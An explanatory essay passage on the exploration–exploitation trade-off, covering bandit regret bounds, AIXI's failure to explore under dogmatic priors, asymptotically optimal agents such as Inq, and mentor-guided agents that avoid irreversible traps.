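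Russo and Van Roy deliberately count only information about which action is best. They describe a shop that may show a customer any selection of products, where showing all of them is always best. An agent that valued every fact about the customer's tastes might hide the favourite product to find out the customer's second choice.

A strategy called the knowledge gradient can stop exploring too early because it counts only how much one result would improve the next choice. In the two-action example, after a single failure, one success could no longer change the agent's choice, so the agent stops exploring for good, however many rounds remain.

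For K actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of information-directed sampling, averaged over the prior, is at most

√(½ × K × initial entropy × T)

The bound is about 78 for the two-action example over 10,000 rounds, far above the actual average of about 2.7. The agent needs a prior and must calculate the information, which can be difficult with many actions. The guarantee also assumes that the prior describes how often each hypothesis is true.

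| Strategy | What the agent must know | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | Number of rounds | About T^(2/3) |
| Epsilon-greedy, constant ε | Nothing | In proportion to T |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε falling as 1/n | Lower bound on the gap | Logarithmic |
| UCB1 | Range of rewards | Logarithmic |
| Thompson sampling | Prior, and how likely each outcome is under each hypothesis | Logarithmic |
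| Information-directed sampling | The same, and how to calculate information | At most about √T, averaged over the prior |

### The least testing that low regret allows

An agent that wants low regret under both hypotheses must keep testing even when B is true. Suppose it stops for good when failures are d ahead of successes. If G is true, this happens with probability 1 ÷ 9^d, and the agent then loses 0.4 in nearly every remaining round. To keep that expected loss small over T rounds, 9^d must be about as large as T, so d must be about ln T ÷ ln 9. For 10,000 rounds, d is about 4.2. If B is true, each trial adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the failure lead on average, so the agent needs about 4.2 ÷ 0.8 = 5.2 trials to reach the stopping point.

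Lai and Robbins proved a general version in 1985. It applies to every strategy whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T in every problem of a given class. Suppose an inferior action succeeds with probability p and the best one with probability m. If the inferior action's success rate could be anything, then for large T the agent must take it at least this many times on average:

ln T ÷ KL(p, m)

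where KL(p, m) = p × ln(p ÷ m) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − m)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence one trial provides, on average, against a success rate of m when the true rate is p. If the new action succeeds with probability 0.1, the agent has to rule out rates just above 0.5, because any of them would make the new action better. KL(0.1, 0.5) is 0.368, so over 10,000 rounds the agent needs about 9.21 ÷ 0.368 = 25 trials. If the agent knows that the rate is either 0.1 or 0.9, it has to rule out only 0.9. KL(0.1, 0.9) is 1.758, which gives the 5.2 trials above. Knowing that only two rates are possible cuts the unavoidable regret from about 10 to about 2.

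*Minimal Exploration in Structured Stochastic Bandits* (Combes, Magureanu and Proutiere, 2017) extends the bound to problems in which the agent knows how the actions' rewards are related. The agent only has to rule out "confusing" hypotheses, which are right about the best action's results but wrongly rank another action higher. If B is true, G is confusing, because the familiar action gives a reward half the time under both hypotheses. If G is true, B is not confusing, because the new action is the best one and its results are evidence against B. In that case, the bound doesn't require the agent to deliberately test the familiar action.

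Combes and his co-authors note that in some of these problems, neither optimism nor Thompson sampling can reach the lowest possible regret. Their strategy estimates the rewards, uses those estimates to calculate how many times each inferior action needs to be tried, and tries the actions that are still short of that number. It beat Thompson sampling in their experiments on linear bandits.

The formula gives only the leading term for a large number of rounds. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) proves that when there are few rounds, any sensible strategy takes an inferior action in a fixed share of them. This early phase lasts about 1 ÷ KL rounds, which is fewer than three for rates of 0.1 and 0.5 but about 5,000 for 0.49 and 0.5. For the closer pair, the leading term would give about 46,000 trials of the inferior action in only 10,000 rounds.

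### Average utility and regret in every case

For a fixed prior and a fixed number of equally weighted rounds, minimising regret is the same aim as maximising expected utility. The agent's choices don't affect the best action's expected total reward, so an agent that maximises its own expected total reward under its prior also minimises regret averaged over that prior.

Bandit strategies and expected utility maximization differ when one of them discounts later rewards or requires low regret under every hypothesis, however improbable. Here are the expected regrets in the two-action example over 10,000 rounds.

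| Strategy | If G is true | If B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy agent | 4,000 | 0 |
| Far-sighted agent, γ = 0.99 | 49 | 1.0 |
| Far-sighted agent, γ = 0.9999 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Explore-then-commit, 11 trials | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 200 | 200 |
| UCB1 | Almost 0 | 46 |
| Thompson sampling | 5 | 2.2 |
| Information-directed sampling | 4 | 2.2 |

Over 10,000 rounds, the far-sighted agent with a discount factor of 0.9999 has lower regret than the Thompson sampler under both hypotheses. If G is true, its risk of settling on the familiar action is only 1/6,561, which adds little expected regret over that period. Over ten million rounds, its expected regret if G is true rises to about 610, compared with about 9 for the Thompson sampler. The far-sighted agent ignores this difference because it gives almost no weight to rewards that far in the future.

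The bandit strategies test too much to maximize discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the far-sighted agent's expected gain over always taking the familiar action is 0.75, and the Thompson sampler's is 0.52. With a discount factor of 0.99, the figures are 11.2 and 10.6. The Thompson sampler's shortfall drops from about 30% to about 5% as the agent becomes more patient.

The far-sighted agent risks settling on the wrong action at any discount factor below 1. Russo and Van Roy show that the same problem affects any fixed rule that assigns one action to each belief. The agent either gets stuck on the familiar action at some belief or never stops taking the new one, so for some prior its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Thompson sampling avoids the problem by choosing at random, and UCB1 avoids it by basing its choice on the round number as well as the evidence.

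### When the two approaches agree

The far-sighted agent behaves more like an optimist as its discount factor approaches 1. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proves this for rewards and beliefs that follow normal distributions. An action's Gittins index, the guaranteed reward that the agent would value equally, approaches

expected reward + z × standard deviation of the agent's belief

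Here z is the number of standard deviations above its mean that a normal variable stays below with probability γ, about 2.3 when γ = 0.99 and 3.7 when γ = 0.9999. The agent therefore assigns a probability of roughly 1 − γ to the action's true average exceeding the index.

With a fixed discount factor, z stays the same while the standard deviation shrinks with each trial, so the agent can eventually settle on one action. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a strategy called Bayes-UCB that also ranks each action by a high quantile of the agent's belief about its value, but uses a higher quantile each round. The agent therefore eventually retries any action it has neglected.

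The agreement holds only for long horizons. Russo warns that upper confidence bounds don't account for how noisy the rewards are relative to the time left. If learning whether an action is good would take 1,000 trials and only 100 rounds remain, most of the information would come too late. A far-sighted agent takes this into account, but an optimistic agent may keep testing the action.

A far-sighted agent is the better choice when its prior is reliable, it knows how much later rewards matter, and it can do the calculations. Bandit strategies are safer when the prior may be badly wrong or the agent may have to continue much longer than expected. UCB1, which uses no prior, gives the strongest protection.

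In practice, the choice of strategy often depends on computation, because the far-sighted agent's exact plan is usually too hard to compute. UCB1 needs only each action's average reward and the number of times it has been tried. A Thompson sampler draws once from its current beliefs and takes the best action for that draw, without having to consider what it might believe later.

### When learning never loses its value

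In all these problems, the best strategy tests less often as evidence accumulates. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) describes a problem in which this would be a mistake. An agent tries to discover an endless sequence of whole numbers. In each round, it guesses the start of the sequence, up to any length it chooses. The reward for a correct guess grows without limit as the guess gets longer, and the penalty for a wrong guess also grows with its length.

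In one version, a correct guess of length k pays 2^k and a wrong one loses 2^(k−1). An agent that knows the first few numbers has a 1/4 chance of guessing the next one. Let R be the reward for repeating what it knows. Guessing one number further earns 2R with probability 1/4 and loses R otherwise, so the agent should expect to lose 0.25R in that round. But a correct guess doubles the reward available in every later round.

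With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating the known sequence forever is worth 10R. Guessing once more and then repeating is worth −0.25R + 0.9 × 1.25 × 10R = 11R. The same comparison holds however much the agent already knows, so it can always do better by stopping its guesses later. An agent that guesses in every round also does badly, because it expects to lose reward each time and never uses what it has learned to earn more.

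Arumugam and colleagues prove that an agent cannot be optimal if it stops exploring for good or explores in every round, and conclude that it must keep mixing exploration and exploitation forever. They compare strategies by which one is ahead as the number of rounds grows, because many strategies in this problem have infinite expected reward. They acknowledge that a best strategy by this standard may not exist.

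They suggest that a language model looking for better and better answers to the same prompt is in a similar position. This comparison is weaker than the proof, which requires unlimited rewards, because the value of an answer to one prompt probably has a limit. If it does, further improvements must eventually be worth less than the search for them, and a discounting agent can again be right to stop.

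## Priors that keep an agent from ever testing them

In a bandit problem, the agent has the same options in every round, whatever it did before. In most real choices, an action affects what the agent can do later. A chess move changes which moves are possible next, and a company that sells its only factory cannot resume production the following week. When actions have lasting effects, an agent may believe that a certain action would ruin everything afterwards. It will then avoid that action and never find out whether the belief is true.

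### An agent that considers every computable world

The theory of general reinforcement learning covers agents in environments like these. In each round, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all rounds so far. An environment gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action, so it is a hypothesis in the sense used here. A policy is a rule for choosing an action after any history. Its value is the expected discounted future reward, scaled so that a reward of 1 in every round has a value of 1. In the two-action example, always taking the familiar action has a value of 0.5 at any discount factor.

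Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an ideal agent for this setting. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could simulate, and its prior favours simple ones. If the shortest program for environment h is K bits long, then

P(h) is proportional to 2^(−K)

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, and that length depends on the machine that runs the program. A universal machine is one that can run every possible program. Any such machine yields a universal prior, which gives every computable environment positive weight.

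AIXI is a far-sighted agent that revises these weights by Bayes' rule. It is a theoretical limit that no computer could run exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states that AIXI solves the exploration–exploitation problem implicitly and stops exploring once it is certain enough. It may reach that certainty too early, as the shopkeepers did when they settled on the wrong price.

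### What AIXI learns

AIXI does learn to predict the results of its own policy. Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 1 in 1,000. AIXI's forecast is a weighted average that includes the true environment's forecast, so it gives any sequence of results at least a thousandth of its true probability. If AIXI's forecasts stayed noticeably worse than the true ones forever, the ratio of AIXI's probability to the true probability would fall toward zero. That ratio cannot fall below a thousandth, so the forecasts must become accurate.

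Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the value AIXI expects from its policy converges to the policy's true value. The theorem covers only the policy AIXI follows, so AIXI's estimates for actions it never takes can stay wrong forever. Leike notes that a Bayesian agent learns enough to act optimally if it sees the results of a policy that explores enough.

### Two standards of long-run success

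Asymptotic optimality requires good choices as well as accurate forecasts. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define a strong version and a weak one. After history h, let V*(h) be the value of the best policy in the true environment, and let V(h) be the value of the agent's own policy there. The agent is

- strongly asymptotically optimal if V*(h) − V(h) tends to zero as the rounds go on
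- weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of V*(h) − V(h) over all rounds so far tends to zero.

This must happen in every environment the agent considers possible, with probability 1 if the results are random. An agent that makes a serious mistake in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on forever can meet the weak standard, because it has made only ten such mistakes after 1,000 rounds, but it does not meet the strong one. Both standards compare the agent with the best policy from its present position, so an agent that has already fallen into a trap still counts as optimal.

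Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. In their example, the action "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing down three times in a row has a value of at most 0.36, compared with 0.5 for up. A strongly optimal agent must therefore eventually stop doing this.

A second environment is identical up to that point. After it, choosing down three times in a row earns a reward of 1 for the third down and every later one, so always choosing down has a value of 0.81. The agent sees the same results as in the first environment, so it acts the same way and never chooses down three times in a row after that point. This proof need not apply to agents that explore at random, but AIXI does not choose randomly.

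That left the weak standard, which Hutter conjectured that AIXI met. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI does not meet it under any universal prior. Lattimore and Hutter call this somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents explore in a principled way.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Orseau's proof, as Leike presents it, uses an environment with a safe action, which gives a reward of 0.5, and an exploratory action, which begins a stretch of rounds with no reward and then returns the agent to where it started. Stretches that begin later last longer, long enough that an agent beginning one in round t has a value of at most 1/t. With a discount factor of 0.9, a stretch that begins in round 100 lasts 44 rounds, and one that begins in round 1,000 lasts 66.

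Suppose AIXI explored infinitely often in this environment. The true value of its policy at those moments would tend to zero. AIXI learns the value of its own policy, so the value it expected at those moments would also tend to zero.

But this environment is deterministic and has predicted every result correctly, so its posterior weight can never fall below its prior weight, w. Taking the safe action forever has a value of 0.5 there, so AIXI always values that policy at no less than w × 0.5, which is 0.0005 if w is 1 in 1,000. Because AIXI chooses the policy with the highest expected value, the value it expects cannot fall below this bound and so cannot tend to zero. AIXI must therefore stop exploring after some round.

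The proof ends with a second environment, which is identical to the first until AIXI has explored for the last time. After that, the exploratory action gives a reward of 1. AIXI never takes that action again, so it loses 0.5 in every later round. Orseau calls this the good enough effect, because the agent decides that its current policy is good enough and that further exploration isn't worth the expected loss of reward.

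Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a numerical example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. One action always yields a reward of 0.5. The other yields 0 until some unknown round i, counting from 0, and 1 from round i onward. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action never yielding a reward, and 1 ÷ [2(i + 1)(i + 2)] to its rewards starting in round i. The agent's discount factor is 0.9.

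The probability that the second action pays from the start is 1/4. If the agent tries it once and returns to the safe action after a failure, the value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

This is higher than 0.5, so the agent should explore early on. Suppose, however, that it tries the second action in round 100 and fails. The probability that the action never pays is now 102/103. Another attempt, at whatever time, has a value of at most

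(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

The agent therefore never tries again, so it won't find out if the action starts working in round 1,000. The same calculation shows that the agent also stops trying for good after any failure in round 9 or later.

### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's theorem does not specify how much AIXI explores before it stops. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI may not explore at all. For almost any policy, they construct a universal prior, which they call dogmatic, that keeps AIXI following that policy.

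The construction begins with an ordinary universal prior, a computable policy π and a small number ε. It then adds a dogmatic world. This world behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts for as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, every reward is zero for ever. In the version in Leike's thesis, the new prior is

(1 − ε) × the dogmatic world + ε × the ordinary prior

Every computable environment keeps at least a fraction ε of its old weight, so the new prior is still universal, and AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own policy.

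Following π never changes the weight of the dogmatic world. Let P(h) be the probability that the ordinary prior gives to a history h in which the agent has always followed π. The dogmatic world gives h the same probability, so by Bayes' rule its posterior weight is

(1 − ε) × P(h) ÷ [(1 − ε) × P(h) + ε × P(h)] = 1 − ε

The agent may still learn a lot about its surroundings as evidence shifts weight among the ordinary hypotheses, but nothing it sees bears on what would happen if it deviated. Similarly, in the two-action example, an agent that always took the familiar action never saw evidence against hypothesis B.

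If the ordinary prior gives π an expected value of V after history h, so does the dogmatic world. Deviating has a value of zero in the dogmatic world and at most 1 elsewhere, so its expected value is at most

(1 − ε) × 0 + ε × 1 = ε

The agent therefore follows π whenever V is greater than ε. It can deviate only when it expects almost no further reward from following π.

### One decision with a dogmatic hypothesis

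We can add a dogmatic hypothesis, D, to the two-action example. If D is true, the familiar action still gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, but the first use of the new action permanently ends all rewards. D has a probability of 0.9, and G and B share the remaining 0.1 in the same proportions as before. The agent can try the new action or keep to the familiar one. In the last column, we assume that trying the new action immediately reveals whether G or B is true, without any loss of reward.

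| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Value of never trying the new action | Highest possible value of trying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.5 | 0.062 |

The agent keeps taking the familiar action, whose results are no evidence for or against D. It would switch only if the familiar action were much worse. If that action succeeded 3% of the time instead of half the time, switching permanently to the new action would have an expected value of 0.03 × 0.9 + 0.07 × 0.1 = 0.034, which is slightly better than 0.03.

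A much lower probability of D would also prevent the test. Without D, the best plan for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has a value of 0.575, so the agent stops testing once the probability of D is above 13%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 18%. No discount factor raises it beyond 19.4%, because even an agent that learned at once whether G or B was true could expect only 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. Greater patience made a lasting mistake less and less likely in the original example, but it hardly helps here because a patient agent also gives more weight to an endless loss.

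### What the dogmatic prior does to AIXI's optimality

Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, however poor, and any margin, there is a universal prior that brings AIXI's value within that margin of the policy's value in every environment. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior built for that policy, AIXI also gets about a third of the bits right, although it could get about half right by tossing a coin. In a bandit problem, AIXI can get stuck on any action whose expected reward isn't zero.

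Dependence on the prior undermines a well-known measure of machine intelligence. Legg and Hutter proposed scoring an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible if the two priors differ. They conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of universal machine.

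They also show that a weaker property, Pareto optimality, does not distinguish AIXI, because every policy has it. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Wherever a rival policy first makes a different choice, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the original choice was made and 0 if the rival's was, so the rival does worse there.

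These negative results have one notable exception. A Bayesian agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if it knows that there are finitely many states and that it can always get from any state to any other, and if its horizon keeps growing. Exploring everything then takes a limited number of rounds, which become a shrinking share of the future the agent cares about. Leike notes that the guarantee fails if the horizon stays bounded, as it does with a constant discount factor. This is because an agent with a bounded horizon considers a very long punishment almost as bad as an endless one.

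### Why predictions agree when behaviour does not

The choice of universal machine matters much less for prediction. A program written for one universal machine can run on another through a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine changes the length of every shortest program by at most a constant. For a predictor that only watches a deterministic sequence, the total number of errors is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence. A different machine therefore adds only a limited number of errors, and predictors with different universal priors come to agree.

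The dogmatic prior with ε = 1/1,024 makes each ordinary program only ten bits longer, since 1,024 is 2^10. A predictor would recover from this handicap after a limited number of errors, but an agent might never recover, because it would have to deviate from its current policy to get the evidence it needs. Two AIXIs with different universal priors can each predict their own results perfectly while following different policies forever, and one may do far worse than the other.

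The indifference prior, also due to Leike and Hutter, constrains behaviour even less. It applies to an agent that cares about only a fixed number of rounds, m. The first m bits of every program serve as a key, which swaps the agent's two actions in each round where the corresponding bit is 1. All keys are equally probable. If m is 1, for example, every environment has an equally probable twin in which the two actions are swapped. The agent expects the same results whatever it does, so every policy maximises its expected utility and its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. Unlike the dogmatic prior, this one stops having its effect if the agent starts to care about more than m rounds.

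### Are these priors too contrived to matter?

One could object that nobody would choose such a prior. Simplicity is supposed to guide AIXI, but the dogmatic prior gives most of its weight to a world that punishes every departure from one particular policy. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind both priors should count as unnatural, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes them.

In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find a natural reference machine by ranking universal machines by how easily they simulate one another. He imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with short translators more likely than long ones, and looked for the long-run share of time spent on each. He proved that no such stable distribution exists. Another idea is to start with a reference machine and allow only machines with short translators to and from it. But this requires a natural choice of starting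 machine, which is the original problem.

The translator rule also fails to exclude simple dogmas, because both translators can be short. By Leike and Hutter's figures, running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes about −log₂ ε extra bits, or ten in the case above. Running the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one takes enough bits to describe π and ε, plus a constant, and a policy such as "always take the first action" has a very short description.

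The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that a typical universal prior prevents all exploration, since the theorem proves only that some do. But Orseau's result doesn't depend on an unusual prior. In the two-action example, a 20% probability of disaster was enough to prevent any test, and many sensible people hold similar beliefs about eating wild mushrooms.

### Universal agents in 2025 and 2026

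Recent papers on universal agents differ on how serious the problem is. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Orseau, say that researchers often consider the choice of universal machine irrelevant in the limit, because any machine can simulate any other with a fixed overhead. That argument is sound for prediction but not for action. They add that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest training an approximate universal predictor or agent on as much data as possible from interesting sources. Such data could help with the underlying problem because it would include the results of actions that the agent would never have taken itself, though not of actions that nobody has taken.

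*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) attributes the problem to practical approximations of AIXI, which may get stuck because, unlike AIXI, they cannot examine every possible future. It proposes adding a drive towards states where the agent has more control. But Orseau's proof shows that AIXI itself gets stuck too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. Such an agent's predictions converge to the truth if one of its hypotheses is true. But the agent can accurately predict what it will do and see without learning what would happen if it took an action it never takes.

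*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) builds random exploration into the agent. The agent has no model of the environment. It predicts how much reward will follow each action, given how it normally behaves, and takes the action with the highest prediction. With a small fixed probability, it picks an action at random instead. Kim and Lee prove that the agent's value eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best possible if its hypotheses include the true pattern of its own future rewards. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the proof requires the agent to choose at random in no more than one round in 1,000. AIXI cannot guarantee any margin below 0.25.

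*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) instead treats the reluctance to test as a safety feature. An agent with an open-minded prior can never rule out that some event it has not yet seen will bring the lowest possible reward from then on. If that reward is very low, even a small probability of it is a strong reason to avoid anything new. In the two-action example, if disaster brought a reward of −10 instead of zero in every round, a probability of just over 1% would be enough to stop any test. The paper's agent leaves exploration to a mentor.

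## Irreversible mistakes and the dispute over forced exploration

AIXI stops exploring once it expects another test to lose reward, and it may then never discover that it was wrong. Several researchers have designed agents that explore more than they would if they only maximized expected utility, and these agents can learn to act well in a very wide range of environments. But some mistakes are permanent. An agent that never stops exploring may eventually enter a trap, a state from which it can never recover the value it has lost.

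### Agents that keep exploring

The table lists four such agents, all of which need the true environment to be among their hypotheses. Strong asymptotic optimality means the agent's shortfall from the best policy disappears over time, while the weak version allows serious mistakes that become increasingly rare.

| Agent | Rule | Asymptotic optimality | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Explores in bursts when it expects to learn enough | Weak | Prior with finite entropy |
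| Thompson sampling | Acts on a hypothesis drawn at random | Weak | None about the type of computable environment |
| Optimistic agent | Acts on the most favourable hypothesis still standing | Weak | A restricted set of environments |
| Inq | Explores at random, more often when there is more to learn | Strong | Finite entropy and a bounded horizon |

Lattimore and Hutter proposed BayesExp, and Leike later revised it. The agent maximises expected utility most of the time. Before each possible burst of exploration, it works out how far it expects its beliefs to move:

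information gain = the sum over h of P(h | evidence) × ln[P(h | evidence) ÷ P(h)]

If the expected information gain is above a threshold, the agent follows the most informative plan for the whole burst. The threshold falls towards zero over time and the bursts get longer. Their length depends on the discount factor, because a burst has to cover most of the future that the agent cares about.

In the two-action example, a far-sighted agent with a discount factor of 0.9 stops trying the new action if the first trial fails. The expected information gain from another trial is then 0.073. If BayesExp's exploration bursts lasted one round, it would try the action again once its threshold fell below 0.073. After a second failure, it would wait until the threshold fell below 0.009.

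Exploration becomes rare because the agent can learn only a limited amount. It can expect to gain no more information in total than the entropy of its prior, which is 0.61 in this example. If the threshold stayed at 0.05, the agent could expect to run at most 12 tests.

For Thompson sampling to work in general environments, the agent must follow the best policy for each hypothesis it draws for a long interval, instead of drawing a new hypothesis every round. Suppose a hypothesis with a probability of 10% predicts a large reward for three unusual actions in a row, while the best policy under every other hypothesis avoids all three. An agent that drew again every round would take all three with probability 1/1,000, compared with 1/10 for an agent that kept its hypothesis.

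Leike and three co-authors proved in 2016 that this agent is weakly but not strongly optimal in all computable environments. According to Cohen and colleagues, it succeeds because the true hypothesis keeps a positive probability, so the agent draws it repeatedly and thoroughly learns the results of the best policy. If a false hypothesis predicts better results, the agent eventually draws it, tests the prediction and finds that it fails.

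Sunehag and Hutter studied optimistic agents. Suppose such an agent has ten deterministic hypotheses and acts on the most favourable one. If the results match, the agent is doing at least as well as the best policy in the true environment. If they don't, it can rule out that hypothesis, which can happen at most nine times.

When results are random, an optimist needs a cut-off for dropping a hypothesis. In the two-action example, it might drop G once the results are more than 100 times as likely under B as under G, which happens when failures outnumber successes by three. If G is true, the agent drops it by mistake with probability 1/729. An infinite list of hypotheses is a worse problem, because there may always be another one that predicts better results.

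### How Inq meets the stronger standard

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) presented Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, the first agent that meets the strong standard in all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic agent can meet this standard, but an agent that explores at random can explore less and less often without ever stopping. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t in round t explores on average about 10 times in the first 10,000 rounds and 14 times in the first million.

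That schedule can still miss rare opportunities. If an opportunity appears only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent will explore in just one of those rounds on average, and it has a 29% chance of exploring in none. Inq avoids this problem by basing its exploration on how much it expects to learn.

Inq considers expeditions of every length. An expedition of m rounds is the plan for those rounds with the highest expected information gain. In any round, Inq may take the first step of a new expedition or the next step of one that it could have begun earlier. It takes each such step with a probability equal to

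the smaller of 1 ÷ [m² × (m + 1)] and η × the expedition's expected information gain

Here η is a constant that the designer chooses. The first quantity caps the total probability of exploring at 1. When Inq doesn't explore, it maximises expected utility.

Inq decides again in every round whether to explore, so it seldom finishes a long expedition. Each step of a three-round expedition has a probability of at most 1/36, so the chance of taking all three in turn is at most 1 in 46,656. An agent that committed to long expeditions would finish more of them, but it would repeatedly give up most of the reward it values, which the strong standard forbids.

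The proof relies on Inq's prior having finite entropy, which limits how much information Inq can gain. If some expedition kept yielding more than a fixed amount, Inq would complete it again and again and gain an infinite amount of information. That is impossible, so Inq's probability of exploring tends to zero. By then Inq has little left to learn from any plan of a fixed length, so its forecasts for all such plans are accurate and it can pick the best one. The horizon must be bounded, as it is with a constant discount factor, because the agent would otherwise need accurate forecasts for longer and longer plans.

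### Why enough exploration destroys an agent

Inq's forecasts end up accurate only for its present position, which may be inside a trap. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues proved that, under one assumption about the true environment, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

1. The agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
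2. In the true environment, the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to 1, the value of maximum reward in every future round. The paper calls this the No Heaven Assumption.
3. It follows that the agent tries everything. In any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, it carries out every computable plan of any fixed length infinitely often.
4. Suppose that destruction remains possible. Some recognisable situation then keeps recurring in which a certain plan would destroy the agent with at least a fixed probability, ε.
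5. The agent carries out that plan again and again. Its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero.

The third step is the surprising one. Suppose an agent has pressed a red button 100 times and gained nothing. Some computable environment fits everything the agent has seen but gives maximum reward forever after the 101st press. If the agent never pressed the button again, it would always do worse than the best policy in that environment, which contradicts the first step. So it must press the button again, and the same reasoning then applies to the 102nd press. The No Heaven Assumption matters because an agent that already receives almost the maximum reward has almost nothing more to gain from the button.

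If ε is 1%, the chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is at most about 1 in 23,000. The theorem doesn't limit how much time passes before these attempts occur, and they may be very far apart because Inq explores less and less often.

The agent can escape destruction only if the fourth step fails, so that after some time no recognisable opportunity for destruction remains. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. The word fits a person or an autopilot, which would lose most of its ordinary abilities if it could do nothing dangerous. It would be odd for a chess program, which never had the power to destroy itself. For weakly optimal agents the conclusion is slightly weaker, since dangerous opportunities may continue as long as the share of rounds they take up shrinks to zero.

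Cohen and colleagues add that BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all try everything even if the No Heaven Assumption is false. They compare this to a worry one of them had as a child, that jumping from a great enough height might make it possible to fly. The child thought this unlikely and never tested it, but was bothered by the possibility of missing out on something wonderful for life.

The argument's first step is the natural one to dispute, because it requires a guarantee for every computable environment. Those environments include worlds in which the laws of physics change tomorrow, and an agent that gives such worlds little weight has no reason to prepare for all of them. Cohen and colleagues themselves say that AIXI's decision to stop exploring looks reasonable in light of their theorem. Much exploration is also safe for an agent that already has a fairly good model. Someone who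 orders an unfamiliar dish, for example, doesn't know how it will taste but is confident that it isn't poisonous.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it expects to learn enough, it lets a mentor, who might be a person, choose the action. Otherwise it maximises expected utility. Its rule for when to ask resembles Inq's, except that Mentee learns about the mentor's policy as well as the environment.

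They prove two results, assuming a bounded horizon and priors that include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Mentee's probability of asking for help tends to zero, and in the long run its value is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position. The second result holds because Mentee learns to predict accurately both what happens when it follows its own policy and what would happen if it followed the mentor's. Mentee would therefore switch to the mentor's policy if that policy were better.

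Mentee may also do better than its mentor. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where some cells gave rewards and others were traps that gave −30 in every later round. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor, and more than BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, which all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help in about 7% of rounds. The comparison favours Mentee, because its mentor had information that the other agents lacked. The experiment also didn't include an agent that simply maximises expected utility.

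A mentor makes exploration safer, but Mentee may still walk into a trap while exploiting if it wrongly believes that an action is harmless. The mentor must also avoid the relevant dangers. Other researchers have suggested letting a human block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this when the human can recognise the danger, since it interferes less with a successful agent. They expect it to fail for complicated sequences of actions that a human would never attempt but might not identify as dangerous.

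Cohen and colleagues describe earlier work by Kosoy on environments with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action, the agent's total regret is finite. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends delegation to an agent that knows neither its environment nor its reward, and assumes an advisor who knows both.

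A far-sighted agent may still need a mentor, even though it already weighs the danger of each test against the benefit. Almost any policy maximises expected utility under some universal prior, so knowing that an agent is far-sighted doesn't tell us whether it will explore sensibly. A mentor can also reduce the conflict between learning and safety, much as parents do when they arrange a child's surroundings so that exploring may lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck.

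### A minimum rate or a better prior?

Supporters of forced exploration want every agent to explore at some minimum rate, whatever its prior. A dogmatic prior could not last, because the agent would eventually try the action it wrongly feared. They also think it may be easier to find a rate that works acceptably with most priors than to check that a prior leads to sensible exploration. A fixed rate does little harm in a computer game that restarts after every loss.

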